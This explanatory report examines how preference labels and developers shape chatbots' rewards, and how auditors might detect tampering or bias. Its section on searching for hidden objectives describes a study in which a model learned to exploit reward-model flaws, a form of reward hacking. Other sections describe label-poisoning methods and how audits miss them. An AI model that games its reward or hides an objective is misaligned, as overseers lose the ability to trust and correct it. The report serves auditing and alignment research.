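The best-known incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involve a means of control other than the reward. In February 2025, its chatbot Grok blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). That July, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", and Grok then posted antisemitic comments (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*).

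Both incidents arose from Grok's system prompt. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without collecting any labels, and can undo the change just as quickly, as OpenAI did on that Sunday night. These cases show that someone at a company can steer a chatbot's politics, but they aren't evidence that anyone did it through the reward. The system prompt and training do interact, since training determines how a model responds to an instruction, and Czopek thinks Grok's training probably contributed to what it posted.

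xAI has also changed who does its labeling. In September 2025 it laid off at least 500 of its data annotators, mostly generalists, according to Business Recorder's *Musk's xAI lays off hundreds of data annotators, Business Insider reports* (2025). The company responded by pointing to a post saying that it was hiring for roles across domains. A company might do this simply to get more expert labels, and the layoffs alone are no evidence of a political aim.

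It is rarely possible to tell from a model's behaviour what caused it. Meta's Oversight Board, a semi-independent body that reviews the company's decisions on speech, asked ten commercial models for political criticism of various governments. The models were much more likely to criticise leaders in countries such as Britain, Japan and the United States than in countries that punish such criticism, including China, Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The board couldn't determine why, according to Associated Press' *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026), but it suggested that the models might have absorbed a bias from their training data, or that companies might have weighed their legal risks. A user who gets a refusal can't tell whether it results from an accident of training or a company's decision.

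### No known case of a paid labeler steering a model

There appears to be no public case of a paid labeler misreporting in order to move a model towards a particular value. The nearest case involves an anonymous contractor who had trained models for several companies, and whose account International Business Times relayed from the news site 404 Media. The contractor sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes deliberately chose the worst one, but gave no sign of wanting the model to hold any particular view, and wondered whether doing so made much difference. In this report's terms, this deliberate misreporting is closer to sabotage, or to a bored worker's protest, than to strategic misreporting.

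The lack of public cases is weak evidence that strategic feedback hasn't occurred. A successful strategist's labels look like honest disagreement, companies keep their comparison sets private, and the contractors who spoke to 404 Media did so anonymously because their employers forbid them to talk to the press. If each case independently had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that none of ten cases did.

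Developers may not be looking for this problem either. The contractors said workers were policed mainly for using AI to do the labeling, which one worker called pretty much the only thing that gets people removed quickly. The reviewers' guidelines list signs to look for, such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. A labeler who works slowly and writes their own comments would pass these checks regardless of their politics.

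The record of deployed systems is some evidence against large conspiracies. Some of these projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. If they all do equal amounts of work, shifting the labels by ten percentage points would take 1,000 people who agree on a goal and keep quiet about it, and someone would probably have talked. The record is much weaker evidence against a small group working on a subject that few other labelers cover.

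Labelers may also have little reason to give strategic feedback. A contractor might not know which model their labels will train and can't see the result. Developers have far more control over the reward and can check whether their changes worked, which is probably one reason the documented cases all concern developers.

### Why developers have to choose, and what can go wrong

Ng and colleagues' theorem makes it hard to object to reward shaping as such. A shaping term that is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged can't make a model refuse to help with a bomb if the best policy under the original reward would help. Any developer who wants a safer model than the raw feedback would produce has to shape the reward in a way that changes the best policy, or achieve the same effect by other means.

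Declining to shape the reward is also a choice. Counting every thumbs-up equally gives more say to people who rate often, and OpenAI's flattering update suggests that their ratings reward flattery. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, training on user ratings alone taught a model to encourage harmful habits. A company rule against flattery or dangerous advice protects people whose interests are not reflected in the average rating. Somebody has to write that rule, and the public can at least identify the company and blame it.

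Developers can also use the same tools to serve the company's own interests, and outsiders see only the finished model. A bonus of 0.2 for recommending the company's products works the same way mathematically as a bonus of 0.2 for advising people to see a doctor. A user might never notice the product bonus, since every individual answer could look reasonable. Cooper and Zafiroglu object that feedback buttons leave this imbalance in place, because companies ask users to rate answers but never ask them what the system should be for. They want companies to discuss its purpose with the public, but concede that letting people deliberate over rules for the model's answers wouldn't by itself shift much power.

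Whether a developer shapes the reward matters less than whether outsiders can find out how it does so and object. A published rule against flattery is therefore much easier to defend than an unpublished instruction about the company's reputation, even if that instruction is harmless.

### How far disclosure helps

The April 2025 update violated OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company's models should behave. The spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it. Publishing a specification therefore doesn't ensure that the reward matches it. The spec did give critics a standard to hold the company to, and OpenAI admitted that stating its goals wasn't enough without strong tests.

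Labelers' guidelines are more revealing because they show how a company turns general principles into judgements. Journalists could see what Apple had changed only because they had two versions to compare. Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* (2025) reported that about 170 pages of Apple's guidelines for ranking answers had leaked by early April 2025. An earlier version had been on the web for some time. Google's guidelines for the people who rate its search results also leaked repeatedly until Google began publishing them.

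Publishing everything would help the people the checks are meant to catch. OpenAI instructs reviewers in its contractor guidelines not to explain why they suspect someone of using AI, since that makes AI use easier to hide. Golden questions also need to stay secret, because they stop working once labelers can recognise them. A company can keep its fraud checks secret, since only cheats benefit from knowing them, and still publish what it asks labelers to value, which honest labelers need to know.

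Companies disclose least about how much weight they give each training signal. OpenAI named the signal it had added but gave no figures, and even Meta's detailed paper says only that the team carefully tuned its mixture of training data. A weight alone might mean little to outsiders, because its effect also depends on β and the scale of the reward. Companies could more usefully publish how the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts differ with and without a given signal. Under the simple formula, outsiders can calculate the bonus from that comparison. If product mentions rise from 10% to 45% of answers, the log-odds rise by 2, and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives a bonus of 0.2.

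The law currently requires less than this. Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. Apple's summary, dated the same day, lists publicly available, licensed and open-source data, data from user studies, and synthetic data (Apple, 2026). Readers can learn from such a list that people's judgements may have gone into a model, but not what the company told those people or how much their answers counted. The EU's AI Act also requires most makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of training content. They must separately document what a model is designed to optimise for, but for regulators rather than the public.

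In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which a company that steers a chatbot towards "undisclosed ideological objectives" may be committing consumer fraud, as The New Republic's *Trusting Chatbots With Our Ballots (at the Worst Possible Moment)* reported. The magazine objects that the government would decide what counts as ideological, and the Trump administration has spent much of the past year attacking AI companies as "woke". A company worried about an investigation could adjust its labelers' guidelines to suit the administration and describe the change as a routine update. A rule meant to protect users from hidden influence would then have led to answers shaped by the government.

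## Auditing comparison sets and the models trained on them

A company's guidelines for labelers show what it asked them to reward, but the labels may reward something else. To find out what they reward, an auditor has to examine the comparison set or the finished model. The auditor may be a company engineer looking for dishonest labelers, or an outsider checking on the company. Both can use much the same methods, although outsiders rarely get access to the comparison set.

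### What a random sample can catch

An auditor can start by reading some of the comparisons. If a share q of the set is bad and the auditor checks n comparisons at random, the chance of finding at least one bad one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A random sample of 300 comparisons has a 95% chance of including at least one bad comparison if 1% of the set is bad, but only a 26% chance if 0.1% is bad. Raising the chance to 95% in the second case would take a sample of about 3,000.

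These figures assume that the auditor can recognise a bad comparison by reading it. That seems reasonable for a planted answer that praises Coca Cola whatever the question, but a false vote on abortion looks like an honest one. If the auditor recognises only one bad comparison in five, the chance of catching at least one when 1% of comparisons are poisoned falls from 95% to 45%.

Ordinary labeling mistakes also make tampering harder to detect. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, had people re-judge 100 random comparisons from HH-RLHF, and these reviewers considered 13 of the original labels wrong. At that rate, a sample of 300 contains about 39 wrong labels before anyone tampers with the data. A 1% attack adds about three more, while chance alone moves the count by about six between samples. An auditor who already knew the normal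 error rate would still need about 4,500 comparisons before a rise from 13% to 14% exceeded two standard errors.

### Describing what a comparison set rewards

Other methods look for patterns across the whole set. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) searched philosophy and ethics journals for work on human values and grouped it into seven categories, from information seeking to justice and rights. Five researchers assigned a category to each of 6,501 items from HH-RLHF. Their agreement on 200 items that all five had labeled was 0.85, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on these categories and ran it over three public datasets. When they checked 500 of its results by hand, 84% were correct.

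The two categories about information and knowledge made up about two-thirds of HH-RLHF and over 80% of each of the other two datasets. Justice and rights made up less than 2% of all three.

These figures mostly describe what the conversations were about and show very little about what labelers preferred. In HH-RLHF, knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen conversations and 33.71% of the rejected ones. Reversing every label would lower knowledge's share of the chosen conversations by only 0.13 points. In one of the other two datasets, the classifier processed only the first answer in each pair, and the third dataset has single answers with no comparisons. *Value Imprint* can still show a developer that a dataset barely covers a subject, which is useful because thinly covered subjects are probably the easiest to poison.

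Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, do use the labels. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by a written list of principles. Findeis and colleagues work backwards from judgements that people have already made, looking for the short list that best reproduces them:

1. Show a language model one comparison at a time, with its label, and ask for principles that would explain the choice.
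2. Group the principles that say nearly the same thing.
3. Keep one principle from each group.
4. Have a language model apply each remaining principle to the comparisons, and count how often it picks the same answer as the labeler.
5. Keep the principles that help most, dropping any that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons.

A list is validated by giving it to a language model and measuring how many of the original choices the model reproduces. The most demanding test reversed the labels in a sample from AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements. GPT-4o reproduced 27% of the reversed labels without a list. With a list drawn from 65 reversed comparisons, it reproduced 66% of the labels on 65 others. In a larger test, with 324 comparisons for drawing the list and 324 for testing it, the figures were 34% without a list and 61% with one. The method can therefore recover a preference that runs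 against the language model's usual judgements.

An attacker would reverse only a few percent of the labels, and step 5 would then be a problem because a principle that applied only to questions about one politician would usually fall below the 10% threshold. The auditor could lower the threshold or run the method on one topic at a time, but would then find more patterns that arose by chance. Findeis and colleagues also warn that several lists of principles may fit the same data equally well, and that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them.

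### Finding features nobody thought to look for

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) convert each answer in a pair into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtract one list from the other to represent the difference between the answers. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such a list into a few recurring parts, then expresses each difference using 32 features, of which about four are active in any one pair.

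A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop any feature whose description doesn't match. They then estimate how much each remaining feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

Across seven datasets, these features predicted labelers' choices with an average score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An ordinary reward model scored 0.766, so the features miss much of what predicts those choices. Movva and colleagues also compared the features with the reasons some Community Alignment annotators wrote for their choices. At least one active feature matched the stated reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features that weren't active in that pair. Three outside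 researchers rated 41 of 47 predictive features as helpful.

The method finds features without labels, so a developer can check what a comparison set can measure before paying anyone to label it. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment were both asked to have conversations about values, but the answer pairs they compared differed in different ways. In PRISM, where the answers came from 21 language models, the pairs differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, where one model wrote four answers meant to reflect different values, they differed more in content. If both answers to every immigration question lean the same way, labelers can't express a preference for the other side. An auditor could use the method to catch a developer who steered a model by choosing which answers to compare.

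Adding the labels showed how much preferences differ between datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. A developer who mixes the two datasets chooses between these preferences by setting the proportions, perhaps without noticing.

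An auditor can easily misread such a result. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability won 34 points less often. Movva and colleagues read the comparisons and found that sustainability wasn't relevant to the questions. The annotators might seem hostile to environmentalism, but 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability where it is relevant, so the pattern should be corrected even though nobody was misreporting.

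### Relabeling flagged comparisons

Movva and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could repair a dataset. They flipped the labels on the 1,000 LMArena comparisons in which one answer most clearly refused a request and the other complied. They trained one reward model on the original labels and another on the altered ones. On a standard safety test where guessing scores 25%, the first model's accuracy was 8.9% and the second's was 46.2%. Differences in their scores on other skills, including maths and following instructions, were within the range of chance.

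This is the clearest evidence that an audit can lead to a useful repair, at least for one conspicuous problem and a 3-billion-parameter reward model. It doesn't show that the labels were strategic, since the people who voted against refusals may honestly have wanted their requests met.

Relabeling is also a powerful way for a developer to steer a model, because it overrules the labelers' votes. Many people would accept this for requests to break the law, but a developer could do the same to votes on responses about immigration. In either case, the records should show which labels the developer flipped and why. Otherwise a later auditor would mistake the developer's preferences for the labelers'.

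The same repair can change evaluations. LMArena ranks chatbots by users' votes. When Movva and colleagues flipped these labels in the ranking data, the Elo ratings of 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro.

### Tracing a reward model's errors to single labels

Influence functions estimate how much each comparison affected the reward model. An auditor first assembles a small set of trusted comparisons, then asks how the model's error on them would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. For a training comparison d, the estimate is

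influence(d) = −(slope of trusted error) · H⁻¹ · (slope of d's error)

Each slope lists how an error changes with each of the model's weights, and H describes how sharply the training error curves around the fitted weights. A positive result means that counting the comparison more heavily in training would make the model worse on the trusted set.

Consider a reward model with only two features, accuracy and length. Take H as 1 in each direction, and suppose the model currently gives every choice a 50% chance. In the one trusted comparison, the chosen answer is one unit more accurate and one unit shorter than the rejected one, which we can write as (1, −1). Each slope is then −0.5 times the feature difference, so the influence is −0.25 times the product of the two differences:

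- A label that favours a longer, less accurate answer, (−1, 1), has an influence of −0.25 × (−2) = +0.5 and is harmful.
- A label that favours a shorter, more accurate answer, (1, −1), has an influence of −0.5 and is helpful.
- A label that favours an answer that is both longer and more accurate, (1, 1), has an influence of 0.

A false vote that has nothing to do with accuracy or length would also score 0, because the trusted comparison doesn't test for it.

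Computing this for a large model used to take too much time and storage. Min and colleagues compress each slope from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which lets them process 100,000 comparisons in about 11 hours, compared with almost 29 for an earlier method.

A test of an influence-based detector used 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. One version of the data had 6.56% of its labels flipped to favour longer answers, and another had 4.17% flipped to favour flattering ones. The detector separated flipped from unflipped labels with a score of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Other statistical detectors scored about 0.6. At an equal false-alarm rate, the influence-based detector caught 14.8 points more of the flattery flips than GPT-4o did.

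The method also found mistakes that nobody had planted. Of the 100 original comparisons it ranked as most harmful, human reviewers judged 47 mislabeled, compared with 13 in the random sample. An auditor who reads this list therefore finds over three times as many errors for the same effort. But the reviewers judged 38 of the labels correct and 15 of the comparisons ties, so deleting all 100 would also have removed a lot of good data.

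Choosing the trusted comparisons is the hard part. Fifty were enough when they came from the same kind of data, but the detector's score fell to 0.620 when Min and colleagues drew them from another dataset. The examples also had to test for the specific bias they were looking for. On a political question, whoever picks the examples decides which side's votes look harmful, so the company could put its own political preferences into the trusted set and then remove honest labelers who disagreed.

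### Screening labelers by agreement

A developer can also audit labelers by comparing each one's choices with the majority's. Suppose 1,000 honest labelers each agree with the majority 70% of the time, and the developer flags anyone who agrees on fewer than 60 of 100 comparisons. The audit would flag about 13 of these honest labelers by chance.

But some honest labelers agree with the majority less often than others. Suppose 900 honest labelers agree 71% of the time, and another 100 hold a minority view that lowers their rate to 60%. The overall average is still about 70%, but the screen now flags about 46 people in the minority and only 6 of the other 900. The minority makes up 10% of the labelers but almost 90% of those flagged.

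The screen is also bad at catching strategists. Someone who would honestly agree with the majority 70% of the time, but votes falsely on five comparisons where they share its view, still agrees on 65 of 100 on average and has only about a 12% chance of falling below the cut-off. The screen would remove nearly half of the honest minority and miss most of these strategists. Removing the minority also shifts the majority on close questions, which makes the remaining members look even more unusual in the next round.

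A fairer screen would use golden questions with clear answers to catch careless workers, and treat low agreement on contested questions as a reason to look further. Asking about the same issue again in different words would help rule out carelessness, but not strategic answering.

### Shifts that many labelers share

Agreement checks fail in the opposite way when a whole group of labelers shifts together, because its members still agree with one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress could cause such a shift. Labelers who have all spent weeks reading distressing material might come to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort.

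If a fraction f of labels comes from people in this state, and the state raises their support for an answer by δ, total support rises by f × δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 points, a 50–50 split becomes 53–47, and the reward gap rises from 0 to 0.12. With β = 0.1, a model that started out giving the favoured answer half the time would give it about 77% of the time after training. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift.

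Shared conditions also make the data look more informative than it is. If labelers work in groups of size n, and ρ measures how similar the judgements are within a group, the number of labels overstates the number of independent ones by a factor of

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

For groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 labelers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. An auditor who ignored this might mistake a week of poor labeling at one vendor for a change in public opinion. Detecting a fall in support from 70% to 60%, which took 84 independent votes in the earlier example, would take about 1,750 votes from groups like these.

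All of this is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has measured ρ among preference labelers, and most of the evidence that such work is distressing comes from content moderation. They propose a pilot in which three versions of Tulu 3, an open model, would answer 200 prompts about topics such as grief, loneliness and plain facts. They report no results yet, and the pilot would only test whether their measures of emotional style work.

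Their proposed test of the labels themselves would be more useful against strategic feedback. It compares votes over a working session, and before and after events such as a change in the guidelines. Drift that grows during a session and disappears after a break would suggest fatigue. A preference confined to one topic that stays steady all day would suggest conviction, although either an honest labeler or a strategic one could produce that pattern.

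### Asking labelers what they meant

Labelers could correct an auditor's reading of their votes. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a tool for this. A language model suggests reasons for picking either option in many pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as "privacy" or "emotional depth". After each choice, the tool shows the person its inferences about up to three dimensions, and the person can confirm or edit each inference.

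Two experiments tested the approach, one on moral dilemmas and the other on films. Each had about 450 participants, who made 20 choices each. A model based on the named dimensions predicted other choices better than one based on the same number of random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people confirm or remove the inferences added another 4.5 points for dilemmas but had no measurable effect for films. Letting people adjust each inference on a five-level scale did help for films, adding 2.6 points.

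In the film experiment, people who could only confirm or remove inferences clearly preferred the edited summary, although it predicted their choices no better. A labeler's approval of a summary is therefore weak evidence that the summary is accurate.

The tool has not yet been properly tested on chatbot answers. The researchers generated dimensions for them but ran no experiment with people, and those dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with 14–17% for dilemmas, films and wines. The tool could help an honest labeler explain that they objected to an irrelevant remark about sustainability, not to the subject itself. But a strategic labeler could also edit the inferences dishonestly, and a false statement about a whole dimension might shift the model more than a single false vote.

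### Searching the trained model for a hidden objective

An auditor can also look for the effects of tampering in the finished model. Researchers led by Anthropic tested how well this works in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model on documents describing made-up flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also began to exploit flaws that the second stage had never rewarded, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

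Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, used sparse autoencoders to examine the model's internal workings, and tried to make it reveal the objective in conversation. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and it didn't find the objective. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access mattered, but the result suggests that auditors shouldn't rely on conversation alone.

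This search was probably easier than a real one would be. The training documents described the flaws in plain words, so a team could find them by searching the data. Strategic labelers leave only votes, and no single vote reveals their goal. The teams also knew there was something to find in the model.

Later work has tried to automate the search. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI investigator working alone found the same planted objective in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many investigators raised the rate to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret political loyalties. Models that learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from example conversations. This is discouraging for audits of RLHF, because comparisons are more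 like example conversations than like documents.

### Who can audit a developer

A company's own staff have the best access, but they would have to report on their employer. An outside firm is more independent, but less so if the company chooses it, pays it and decides which questions it may ask. A regulator could demand records without the company's agreement, but would need staff who can use them. Academics are mostly limited to public datasets, and the findings about HH-RLHF and LMArena may not apply to the private data behind current chatbots.

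What an auditor needs depends on the question:

| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Could the comparisons measure a given preference? | Prompts and answer pairs |
| Which kinds of answer won? | The same, plus the labels |
| Did a group of labelers shift or coordinate? | Labeler codes, times, vendors, task assignments and guidelines |
| Which labels most affected the reward model? | The reward model's weights, its training data and a trusted set |
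| Did the developer add its own reward? | The starting and final models, β and the weight on each signal |
| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Preferably its weights and all its training data |

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk reach a similar conclusion about the third question. To test whether distress changes labels, they would need each person's ratings over time and records of working conditions and exposure to distressing material. Companies currently keep this data private.

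An auditor also needs to verify that the company has handed over the data it used for training, since it could supply a cleaned copy. The auditor can calculate the reward gap from the change in the model's answers, as with the product bonus earlier, and compare it with the gap that the labels imply. If labelers split evenly on product mentions but the model's answers imply a gap of 0.2 in favour of mentioning the product, something other than those labels must explain it. A single gap is weak evidence, since labels on other prompts also affect the result, but the same gap across hundreds of product questions would be a good reason to ask for the training code.

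Companies have fair reasons to limit access, since comparison sets can contain private conversations and model weights are valuable. But an auditor can work on the company's premises, and screening labelers requires only a code that links each person's votes, not their names.

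## Studies of larger and more varied labeler pools

Only 115 people made the roughly 169,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) note in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Each supplied nearly 1,500 on average, so a single labeler could have changed almost 1% of the dataset. Researchers have since recruited much larger pools, mainly so that models reflect more people's views. The size and variety of a pool also affect how much a strategic labeler can influence the model and how much reason they have to try.

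### How much people's preferences differ

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific and paid them £9 an hour. The participants came from 75 countries, and the British and American samples roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Each person wrote their own prompts, some about personal values or controversial subjects, and scored answers from up to four language models on a sliding scale. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

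Kirk and colleagues tested how the choice of raters would affect which of the 21 existing models was picked, but didn't train a model on these scores. They drew small groups at random, picked each group's highest-rated model, and measured how well it suited everyone else. Groups of 10 picked a poor model more often than groups of 100. In the American sample, groups of 100 white people tended to pick a model that suited the whole sample better than the one picked by a representative 100, but suited non-white participants worse. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the less representative group. No model pleased a majority, as even the most popular one had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown beside three others.

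Participants' backgrounds also affected what they asked about. People from the United States raised abortion more often than people from any other region. An international pool that writes its own prompts could therefore supply fewer honest votes on abortion, which would make false votes there more effective.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, recruited by the polling company YouGov. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to reflect different values. Some prompts contrasted religious tradition with secular reasoning, and others contrasted security with self-expression. Preferences varied widely along both dimensions in every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their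 answers leaned secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of the human preferences.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether such uniform answers limit what a model can learn. They trained Llama models on PRISM's prompts, with GPT-4o choosing whichever answer better fitted a given value. When the answers were sampled independently, the trained models expressed that value better than the originals only about half the time. When the answers came from one model told to write four with different values, fine-tuned models did so 70–90% of the time.

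Community Alignment, a dataset collected with the second approach, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. A labeling platform hired the annotators at $28 to $90 an hour. The training experiments varied the answers being compared and used an AI judge to label them, so they don't show how a different group of people would have changed the model.

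In the largest and newest of these studies, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in Britain and the United States compared 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from Mistral came second among British participants under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over.

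Politics may affect people's labels more than the small political difference suggests, because participants chose their own topics and the ranking averages over recipes and coding questions as well as elections. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to carefully recruited participants, so they have a commercial interest in showing that recruitment matters.

### A short list of reasons

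*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) seems to point the other way. It reports that 21 preferences capture more than 89% of the variation across individuals. The researchers gave GPT-4o 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena) and asked it why each voter might have preferred the winning answer. GPT-4o produced 4,469 different preferences. The researchers grouped these and kept the 21 categories that appeared in at least 1% of the data, led by clarity, thoroughness and accuracy.

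The 89% is the share of GPT-4o's suggested preferences that fall into those categories, and doesn't measure how much people differ from one another. In a check with 50 people, participants selected GPT-4o's explanation more than 70% of the time, but they were explaining strangers' votes, not their own.

Two labelers could both say they value accuracy and still disagree about which answer on immigration is accurate. They could also agree on the list but weigh its items differently, as the labelers in the strategyproofness proofs do. The 1% cut-off would probably remove a preference that mattered on only one political question. The result is good evidence that a short vocabulary can describe most votes on a website with many technical questions, but weak evidence that people want the same things.

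### Models trained on different pools

In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) compared models trained on different people's feedback. They chose a panel of 145 PRISM participants by sortition, the random selection method used for citizens' assemblies. Quotas for age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status made the panel resemble the US adult population. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with DPO, once on the panel's comparisons and once on those of all 1,394 participants with usable data.

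GPT-5.2 judged the models' answers to 3,000 questions against principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. It chose the panel model's answer over the full-pool model's 61.8% of the time. Only 56 of the 145 panelists came from PRISM's American study, so the quotas made the panel resemble Americans more in demographics than in nationality.

Better representation may explain only part of this win. Sana and colleagues also trained a model on everyone's data, weighting each person by their chance of selection. They prove that this gives the same training objective as averaging over all possible panels, yet the weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52% of the time. The gap between 52% and 61.8% may reflect the particular panel, since the main experiment used just one. The panel model also saw each comparison about 20 times, while the full-pool model saw each one twice. The panel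 model still ranked first after a shorter training run.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They then trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants, repeating this with seven different starting models. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between white and Black participants' models was similar. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

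How they combined ratings mattered more than any of these changes to the pool. Keeping every rating cut toxicity by 24 points, averaging the ratings for each answer cut it by 23, and taking the majority rating cut it by 16. The amount of data can't fully explain these differences, because averaging and majority voting both leave one rating per answer. But averages also respond to exaggeration, so a developer who uses them to preserve honest disagreement gives strategic labelers more influence over the result. Neither experiment tested this risk, because no false ratings were planted.

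### Why variety can increase the temptation to lie

Recruiting a more varied pool that matches the public, or weighting labelers to match it, corrects a skewed sample. If the public splits 50–50 on a question and the pool splits 60–40, more labels from the same pool will only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure. These methods address honest disagreement, since everyone in the original pool may have told the truth.

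Adding people also reduces each person's influence. The average labeler in HH-RLHF supplied 0.87% of the comparisons, compared with 0.03% for the average annotator in Community Alignment. But a developer can make a pool more representative while increasing each person's influence. In the experiment by Sana and colleagues, each of the 145 panelists had about 0.7% of the weight, roughly ten times the average share in the full pool.

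Labelers with more varied preferences also have more to gain by misreporting, because honest reports produce a result further from what some of them want. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that people with identical preferences have no conflict for an aggregation rule to resolve. Suppose three labelers each request a level of bluntness and the developer trains the model to the average. If all three want 5, the average is 5 and nobody can gain by lying. If they want 4, 5 and 6, the average is still 5, but the third labeler can raise it to 6 by asking for 9. If they want 2, 5 and 8, the third can raise it from 5 to 8 by asking for 17.

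For a labeler acting alone, the size of the pool probably matters more than its variety. One false report among 3,603 barely changes the result, so the labeler may see little reason to lie. But a varied pool is more likely to contain a group whose members want the same change and could achieve it by acting together.

### A coordinated bloc

Suppose labelers' opinions on some scale follow a standard normal curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A bloc makes up a share p of the pool, and all its members report the same extreme value. The remaining labelers are honest and still follow the curve. The median is then the point m at which half of all reports lie below it:

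(1 − p) × Φ(m) = 0.5

where Φ(m) is the share of honest opinions below m. For a bloc of 10%, Φ(m) is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, which puts the median at 0.14. The mean moves by p times whatever value the bloc reports.

| Bloc's share of the pool | Shift in the median | Shift in the mean if the bloc reports 3 | Shift in the mean if it reports 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.9 | 3.0 |
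| 45% | 1.34 | 1.35 | 4.5 |

The bloc can push the mean as far as it likes by reporting a more extreme value. The median resists exaggeration, as in the earlier three-labeler example, but a large bloc can still shift it considerably. If the bloc makes up 30% of labelers, the median is a value that 71% of the honest labelers consider too high, and at 50% the bloc controls the result.

Real rating scales have a maximum and a minimum, which also limits how far a bloc of labelers can move the mean. If honest scores average 50 on a scale that stops at 100, a bloc of 10% of labelers can raise the average only to 55.

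The figures in the table depend only on the bloc's share of the pool, so they stay the same in a larger pool, but the bloc needs more people to reach a given share. A tenth of a 100-person pool is ten people, who could organise in a group chat, whereas a tenth of Community Alignment's annotators is 360.

### Duplicate accounts and near-identical answers

One person can gain the influence of a bloc by opening more accounts. A strategyproof rule doesn't prevent this, because it only removes the gain from misreporting preferences. Under random dictatorship, for example, each of 1,000 labelers has a 0.1% chance that the model will follow their preferences. Someone who opens 100 accounts raises their chance to about 9%, even if they report truthfully from every account.

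*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) addresses a separate problem caused by near-identical answers. Standard reward fitting can act as a Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 75% prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 60% and B's is 57.5%, so A comes first. If someone adds a copy of C with one word changed, A's average stays at 60% but B's rises to (40 + 75 + 75)/3 = 63.3%, so B overtakes A although nobody's opinion has changed.

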